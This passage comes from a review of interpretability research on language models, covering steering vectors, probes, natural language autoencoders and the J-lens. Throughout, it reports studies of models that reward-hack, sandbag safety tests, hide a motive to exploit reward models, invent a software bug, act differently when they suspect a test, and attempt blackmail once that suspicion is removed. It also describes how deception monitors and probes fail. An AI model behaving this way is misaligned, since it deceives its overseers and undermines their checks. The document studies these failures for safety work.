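where J is a matrix that records how sensitive each output score is to each coordinate of the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then v + n has the same effect as v, and so does v plus any multiple of n, which makes infinitely many equivalent vectors. The proof assumes that the approximation holds, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering has some effect at all. It also needs a vector n that has no effect on any prompt, although J changes from prompt to prompt.

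Real models may have no such n. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and found that every direction after layer 8 affects some later component. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead counted the directions along which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts, and found between 57 and 139 in spaces of 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions. This count doesn't show which directions the later layers respond to. If each prompt contributes one activation, the count could not have exceeded 199 in any model.

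Their experiments used five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector to v changed average trait scores by only 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations compared with v alone. The sum still contains v, so this result shows that adding an unrelated vector barely changes v's effect on the trait, but not whether another vector could replace v. The two edits were also far from equivalent in their effect on the next token, since a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the output scores 54 to 105% as far as v did.

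Comparing two ways of making the vector comes closer to a replacement. The cosine between the difference in means and the first principal component ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet trait scores under the two vectors differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. The most extreme pair, for sentiment in Llama, pointed in partly opposite directions. Similar scores for such a pair could mean that both vectors work, or that neither changes sentiment much.

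Better evidence of replacement came in 2024, when a researcher found hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a language model write code. These vectors may still share a component along one direction. The squares of their cosines with that direction need only add up to 1 or less, so a hundred perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.1 with it. If each is made ten times as long, it moves the model as far along that direction as a vector of the original length pointing straight along it. The finding is therefore compatible with a single direction for writing code, but any one of the vectors would be a poor guide to it.

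One way to make the answer unique is to choose the shortest vector that produces the desired change in output. In the small example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) both equal (0.8, 0.4, 0) plus a part that has no effect on the output, so (0.8, 0.4, 0) is the shortest vector that raises the output by 2. But which vector is shortest depends on the choice of inner product, and the model's behaviour does not determine that choice.

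### Vectors trained on one example

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that some steering vectors trained by gradient descent on one prompt also work on many others. One experiment used a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose harmful actions in fictional scenarios, but only when the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring the model. The experimenters trained each vector on a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector turned 93.4% of benign choices harmful, and subtracting it turned 83.4% of harmful choices benign. An earlier vector, based on differences between activations, had made the model choose the harmful action whether it was added or subtracted.

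A single prompt contains no information about the other scenarios, so the vector must be acting on something that the model's responses to them have in common. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but weaker evidence that the model itself uses the vector to represent harmful choices, because any vector with a large enough effect on the mechanism would also work.

The results also varied a great deal with the training example. The experimenters used the same settings to train 24 vectors to stop a small Gemma model from refusing harmful requests. The best vector succeeded on 96.9% of requests, but only three succeeded on more than 70%.

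### Steering through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed how an edit can succeed along a direction that does not carry the concept in ordinary use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third neuron passes x to the output. The first, called disconnected, varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second, called dormant, could affect the output but is always 0.

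If we now run the network on the input 1, we get the activation (1, 0, 1). Replacing the part of this activation along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from the input 5 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as though its input had been 5, although the third neuron has not changed. The first neuron differs between the two inputs, and the edit carries that difference into the second neuron, which feeds the output. Replacing the value of either neuron alone with its value from the input 5 would have left the output at 1.

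Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and stop just before the other. For example, after "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", the model had to supply "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use it to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 had been found to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the gradient-based method from the sentiment experiments, to find one direction for name position in that MLP and another in the residual stream. They swapped values along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

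The table shows how far each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, and how often it put the wrong name ahead. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average. For the MLP, the "connected part" of the direction is what remains after removing the part that has no effect on the MLP's output. For the residual stream, it is the part that can affect the most important later heads.

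| What they swapped | Reduction in lead | Wrong name wins |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. If the MLP direction carried the name's position, this swap should have had the same effect as swapping the direction alone. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, since every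 update at a position passes through it.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, objected to the word "illusion". They applied the connected-part test to the small network's third neuron, which is supposed to be the genuine case. The connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an edit along it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test too. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the illusory direction, which is a better result than the genuine one's. If we rescale the connected parts to length 1, both give exactly 5, so the test cannot pick out the right direction in this network with or without rescaling.

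Wu and colleagues also had doubts about Makelov and colleagues' experiments. GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues regarded an edit that changes 4.2% of its answers as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same signal, and that three edits of this size would be enough to change the answer. In another experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction might not work for any other pair.

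The deeper disagreement is about which description of a network is true. The small network can be described as computing x − x + x, with the illusory direction carrying the first x and another direction cancelling it. On this description, the edit changes a real contribution that the network normally cancels out. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain pairs of strong signals that cancel almost perfectly. The result with random weights supports them. If a search finds an effective direction in an MLP that has learned nothing, finding one in a trained MLP is not evidence that training put the concept there. Both groups agree about where the position information is in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and could change 70% of answers through the residual stream, but only 4% through the MLP.

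### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers sometimes treat a successful edit at one layer as confirmation that the layer stores what they edited. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right city. The method then restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They edited each fact with ROME, which changes one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

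The edits did not work better where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason for the weak relationship is that edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But this also makes a successful edit very weak evidence of where the model stores a fact.

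The dormant pathway is a possible explanation. In the middle layers of a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an edit along one direction in the MLP's activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit almost completely stopped working. Edits of this kind can therefore succeed in an MLP that plays no role in recalling the fact. Similarly, if a steering vector for flattery works best at layer 15, that layer is a good place to intervene, but the model may represent flattery elsewhere.

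### Maps that fit any algorithm

A more ambitious intervention tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm, such as "the repeated name comes first", and look for an alignment map, an invertible function that maps each activation to new coordinates, some of which hold the variable. They swap those coordinates between two inputs, reverse the map and let the network continue. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm would give. In distributed alignment search, the map is linear.

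Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a restriction on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs produce different activations and that a layer's activations can lead to every possible output. Roughly, this works because each activation then identifies its input. A flexible enough map can look up the value that the variable would have for that input, even if the network never computes it, and then produce an activation that leads to the required output. Using such maps, they reached 100% accuracy on the Mary-and-John task with language models that had random weights.

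Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear maps, but then they must assume that the network encodes the variable linearly. If they allow nonlinear maps, they can find curved and layered representations, but they have no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Much of the work that Lee and colleagues surveyed assumes linearity, and results that depend on this assumption cannot establish it. Sutter and colleagues did find that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity of the map needed may be more informative than the accuracy it reaches.

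### Findings in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in them. They tested so many regions that some were bound to seem responsive by chance, and they deliberately left out the usual correction for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from networks with random weights.

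| Method | What researchers found in random networks |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution, which marks the parts of an input that matter | Maps that still look plausible |
| Probes | Accuracy well above guessing |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features that seem interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | Many incompatible circuits that fit the behaviour |
| Alignment maps | Algorithms that the network seems to carry out |

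The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If k of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

so 20 copies are enough to reach 0.048. In one test, linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a language model of 2018, far better than guessing. None of them did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn that "horrible" is a bad sign.

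A second test repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment on places with a small Pythia model. A probe on the embeddings, before any layer had run, reached an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to 0.38 by the end, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore add to the map of places, but the embeddings of the place names already contain much of what the probe finds. Comparing the probe only with guessing would wrongly attribute that information to the later layers.

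### Controls for the stronger inference

To claim that a model uses a direction, a researcher needs to rule out these alternatives. The four tests that Zou and colleagues proposed are not enough, because the illusory direction in the three-neuron network passes all of them. It passes the correlation test because scores along it rise in step with the input, and the table shows its results on the other three tests for an input of 1.

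| Direction | Output after swapping in the value for 5 | Output after removal | Output after restoring only this direction | Activation after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), illusory | 5 | 0 | 1 | (3, 2, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1), the third neuron | 5 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 5) |
| (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 0 | 1 | (5, 0, 5) |

Only the last column distinguishes them. Real inputs always produce activations of the form (x, 0, x), so only the edit along (1, 0, 1) stays within the natural range. A difference in means would find this same direction. One has to check the whole activation, including directions the edit was not supposed to change, because the illusory edit used a value from a real input and would pass a check along the edited direction alone. In this example the check also rejects the third neuron, which does carry the signal, so it is better at showing that an edit resembles ordinary processing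 than at finding which part carries the signal.

Removal and restoration are still worth doing, but a null result is hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing A or B alone doesn't change the output, although the network uses both. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 does change the output, so adding activity can reveal a pathway that removal misses.

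Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much effect any edit of that size would have. This is a weak control, because a vector can have a larger effect than random ones just because its direction is among those to which the later layers are most sensitive. A stricter control repeats the whole procedure for finding the vector, with shuffled labels or with randomised weights in the part of the model under study. The search through random MLP weights was a control of this kind, and it revealed a problem that a comparison with ordinary random vectors would not have.

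Showing that an edit is specific requires measuring more than the intended behaviour. The perpendicular vectors in the first experiment seemed harmless when measured with a classifier for one trait, but they changed the next-token scores almost as much as steering did. If the same edit also works at other layers, its success at the chosen layer is weak evidence about that layer in particular.

Testing an edit on new data guards against vectors that fit only their training examples, which was the objection to directions trained on one pair of facts. It does not rule out a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP direction, which works through such a pathway, on new names, places and sentence patterns, and it still had its effect.

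The best evidence that a model uses a direction comes from finding what produces activity along it and what responds to that activity. Makelov and colleagues found that the attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to their residual stream direction, and that its cosine similarity with the direction the later heads are most sensitive to is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Zou and colleagues gave no comparable account of their honesty vector, so their steering results show that the model responds to the vector but not that the model uses it to determine whether it lies.

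## How much transparency do reading and editing give?

Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering as a way to make AI systems more transparent, but transparency can mean three different things. Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent cheats. It might want an alert whenever the agent cheats, which requires only detecting a property the company has already named. It might want to know whether the agent would cheat if it believed nobody was checking, which requires predicting behaviour under a different internal state. Or it might want a complete account of what causes the agent to write the code it does, including causes nobody has thought of.

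### Detecting deception and cheating

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The training material was simple, such as the contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest that Zou and colleagues had used. They then tested the probes in situations where the model had a reason to deceive, such as when it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, where guessing would give 0.5. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence.

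Deception may be rare, in which case even an accurate probe would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. Responses that merely discuss deception may also raise more false alarms than ordinary chat, since the 2023 lie detector responded to the topic of lying as well as to lies. Cooney found that probes that work on lies told under instruction can be much less accurate on models trained to lie.

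Cheating on coding tasks is a more common problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts across three of the most capable open models and three sets of tasks. These figures include a wide range of behaviour, such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. When reward hacking is this common, even a mediocre detector's alarms will mostly be correct.

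Goodfire's probe uses a difference in means computed from simple synthetic code examples. It detected cases that a second language model missed when it read the written reasoning, and it generalised well beyond its training data. It also takes little compute, which matters because a single investigation at Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts. To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One describes computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another describes an image program that hid information it would need later. The direction therefore seems to represent gaming a measure in general. But these texts only describe cheating, so the probe may also respond when a model explains cheating to a student.

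### Removing the suspicion of being tested

Developers test whether a model behaves well under temptation, but recent models often recognise such tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, so auditors have tried removing the suspicion.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors told the model in one prompt that it was being tested, gave it a matched control prompt, and took the difference between the two sets of activations at every layer. They then subtracted these difference vectors while running the model through nine alignment tests. In six of the tests, the model had shown almost no suspicion even without steering. In the other three, stronger steering steadily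 reduced both how often the model mentioned a test and a separate measure of unspoken suspicion.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), another Anthropic paper, reports a similar edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same kind of blackmail scenario as in the emotion experiments. The researchers chose more than two dozen words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and removed each activation's component along the corresponding directions. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. With the edit, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

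An event with a true rate of 1.7% has about a 5% chance of never occurring in 180 runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the increase. Damage to the model probably doesn't explain it either, because random damage would seldom produce a coherent plan for blackmail. The experiment therefore suggests that the unedited model was capable of blackmail in this scenario and that its suspicion helped prevent it. The edited model still refused in the great majority of runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

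We can't infer from the edited model how often the original would blackmail someone in a real company. Words such as "experiment" and "testing" have many uses, so removing their directions everywhere may disrupt other reasoning. The edit may also work partly by keeping the model from writing the word "test", which it would otherwise reason from. This can't be the whole explanation, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even in the 29% of runs in which it didn't mention a test. Removing the model's suspicion is also different from giving it reason to believe the situation is real, because a score of zero after projection isn't necessarily neutral.

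Auditors can check such a prediction by making the test more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests this way, and measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in each. If rewriting a scenario and editing the activations increased misbehaviour by similar amounts, the edited model's behaviour would be stronger evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

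### Causes that nobody has named

A probe can detect only what it was built to detect. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts entirely in English. Probes for lying, flattery and cheating would not have explained this. The cause was faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. The model had apparently learned to look for signs of the user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to this explanation.

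Persona vectors have the same limitation, because the pipeline begins with the name of a trait. A longer list of concepts would help, but nobody could know when it was complete. Even a score for every concept would not explain how the concepts combine to produce a response. Editing does not solve the problem, because different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts, but their dictionaries can have unpredictable gaps, and somebody has to work out what each direction means.

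### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the Russian problem with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of ordinary text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation a in place of a word and writes an explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an activation r(z). Training reduces the average of

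|a − r(z)|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations more probable when they lead to accurate reconstructions. Researchers measure success as

1 − (average of |a − r(z)|²) / (average of |a − m|²)

where m is the mean activation. This is the share of the variation in activations that the text preserves, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs that the paper evaluates.

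This training objective does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on texts in which Claude guesses what a model would be attending to at the end of a passage. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text that still led to good reconstructions.

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also use it to make steering vectors. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and the explanation already mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation z, along with related words, to get a new text z′. They then added a multiple of r(z′) − r(z) to the activation. About half the time, the new line ended with "mouse" or "house".

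A second experiment is more informative because the edited explanation didn't name the desired output. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers earned a reward, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more likely. The explanation therefore seems to have captured something about the situation that influenced the model's choice.

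Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures unspoken suspicion by taking 50 random tokens from each transcript and counting the transcript as suspicious if any of the 50 explanations mentions a test. It reports suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned its suspicion. These percentages are useful mainly for comparisons, because sampling 500 tokens would produce higher ones. In the blackmail test, the method found suspicion less often than Claude stated it outright.

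The researchers also gave NLAs to an automated auditor investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's training documents had described a fictional study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. The auditor, which had no access to the training data, found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

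The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it might have been repeating what it had learned about the fictional study instead of reading the activation. But an NLA trained at a later layer, which also began as a copy of that model, did not mention reward models. The activation at the chosen layer therefore probably did influence the verbalizer's output.

### Good reconstructions from false explanations

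NLA explanations often contain false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether good reconstructions depend on true statements. It trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's best guesses, and the other from explanations that Claude deliberately made false. Claude then checked the statements in the finished explanations against the original texts.

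| | Started from best guesses | Started from false explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Variation preserved before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variation preserved afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

An NLA can therefore preserve most of the variation in activations while almost everything it writes is false. This may be partly because even the false explanations usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each explanation, which describes that last token, reached 0.67. False statements may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to decode.

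Training did remove one kind of error. When the experimenters ended every starting explanation with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, because it used up space without helping the reconstruction.

NLAs for larger models produce true statements more often. In the NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about a passage's theme were true, compared with 24% of statements about specific details. Yet this NLA preserved less of the variation in its model's activations than the small Qwen NLA did, so the reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether the explanations are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and checking important findings with another method. Readers can check a claim about the passage against the passage itself, but they have no similar text for checking a claim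 about what the model suspects.

NLAs are also expensive. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is much cheaper and returns a ranked list of words instead of an explanation. It is a development of the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. The J-lens first converts the activation with a matrix J, which is the average of

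∂(final activation at position t′) / ∂(activation at the chosen layer and position t)

over 1,000 texts and over positions t′ at or after t. Like the matrices that Hernandez and colleagues computed for relations, J records how sensitive later coordinates are to small changes in earlier ones. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens ranks words by their scores in UJa, where U is the model's final matrix.

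Each row of UJ is a vector for one token. Moving an activation slightly along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. The average matters because in a single sentence the same change might make the word more likely for reasons specific to that sentence.

In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these vectors are typically active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding a few of these vectors together with no negative coefficients. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation.

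Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes edits that test prediction better than the blackmail experiment does, because the researchers knew in advance what a successful edit should produce. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. "Spider" appears in the J-lens before Claude answers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

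The J-space also has a large effect for its size. The researchers split each vector for a whole concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. They had the model think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice by swapping one part or the other, with both scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new choice among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. The share of variation a method covers is therefore a poor measure of how complete an account it gives.

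When the researchers removed the strongest J-space components, the model almost completely failed at multi-step reasoning but could still write fluently, judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A model can therefore act on information without using its J-space representation. The researchers warn that a thoroughly practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space, so they do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

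The lens can still reveal things that the text does not. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a software bug, so it invented one. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model switched from searching to inventing, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything suggesting deception. In the Claude model with the hidden motive, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never in a comparison model. But the researchers looked for those two words because they already knew the motive. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice them among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant". The lens also misses concepts that no single token names, and its lists don't show how their words are related.

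### Outside reviews and a failed replication

Anthropic compared the J-space to the global workspace, a theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, called the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it offers a testable, mechanistic version of the theory. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model in the same set of invited commentaries (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He considered the lens useful for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less so for confirming them.

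The Anthropic paper divides Claude's layers into an early group, a middle group in which the J-space operates, and a late group that prepares the output. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Erik Hoel found no clear division of this kind when he applied Anthropic's code to open models. Researchers may therefore need to validate the J-lens separately for each model. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, Hoel also objected that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness, but that objection matters less for transparency.

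A replication on two small models, GPT-2 small and medium, failed. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. It was also worse on the five tokens after that, where its averaging over later positions should have helped. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

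This result counts against the claim that the J-lens is a general improvement on the logit lens. It is weaker evidence about the J-space in Claude, because GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Guessing the next token is also a poor test of a method for finding intermediate steps, and the J-lens is bad at it in most of Claude's layers too. The spider experiment would be a better test, but it requires a model that can answer such questions. Researchers are still revising the method. In October 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, announced an improved version called the J++ Lens.

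### Can a model report an edit?

If models could accurately describe their own internal states, developers could ask them about those states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether they can in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), using a method called concept injection. To make a vector for a word, he recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average over other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

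At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In the most important cases, it reported an injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the edit from its own text. But if a model reports only about one in five edits even under the best conditions, its failure to report one is weak evidence that nobody has edited it.

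In a variation, the J-lens researchers started the model's answer for it with a statement that it had detected a thought. The model then named the injected concept in most trials. When they injected nothing, its most likely answer was "elephant", so this version tests whether a model can identify an injected concept, not whether it can tell that an injection took place. Identification depended on the J-space. Vectors outside it produced few correct reports, and disabling the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that best pass J-space content between positions lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%.

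Critics disagree about whether this is introspection. *Response to introspective awareness research* argues that human introspection includes becoming aware of one's own thinking, which Lindsey's definition does not require. Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Under this standard, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with no more computation. In their experiments, models seemed to reason correctly about their own temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) but did not meet the standard.

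The stricter standard is more useful for transparency. If an outsider can read a state more reliably with a probe that uses the same amount of compute, there is little reason to rely on the model's report, especially when checking whether the model is deceptive.

### Is useful control enough?

Some researchers think a method that reliably improves behaviour doesn't need a full explanation. Their best new evidence is a training technique based on the J-space. Its developers took 10,000 unfinished tasks, added a question such as what the most honest course would be, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on its reply to that question. They then tested the model without the added questions. In one test, the model had to report on its progress after the transcript showed it inventing a software bug. Its dishonesty score, on which 0 means admitting the invention and 1 means presenting the bug as real,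 fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. In a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and a similar removal raised it only to 0.23. The technique worked in both tests, but the J-lens explains less of the improvement in the second.

Neither new method provides the mechanism that some people demand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a statement. The J-lens researchers do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. A model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* illustrates why such explanations could be useful. It had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Later safety training made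 it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as a coding agent. Behavioural tests cannot reveal failures in contexts they leave out, but knowing what the training changed might help developers predict where the model will fail.

The appropriate standard depends on what the developer wants to conclude. Detection is enough for choosing which transcripts people should review, because a false alarm only wastes their time. It is also enough for finding a fault like the one behind the Russian replies, since the researchers could confirm the explanation in the training data. Declaring a model safe because no method found anything wrong is much harder to justify. The developer would need to know how much dangerous reasoning the methods miss, and the J-lens researchers leave to future work the question of how much their own method covers.
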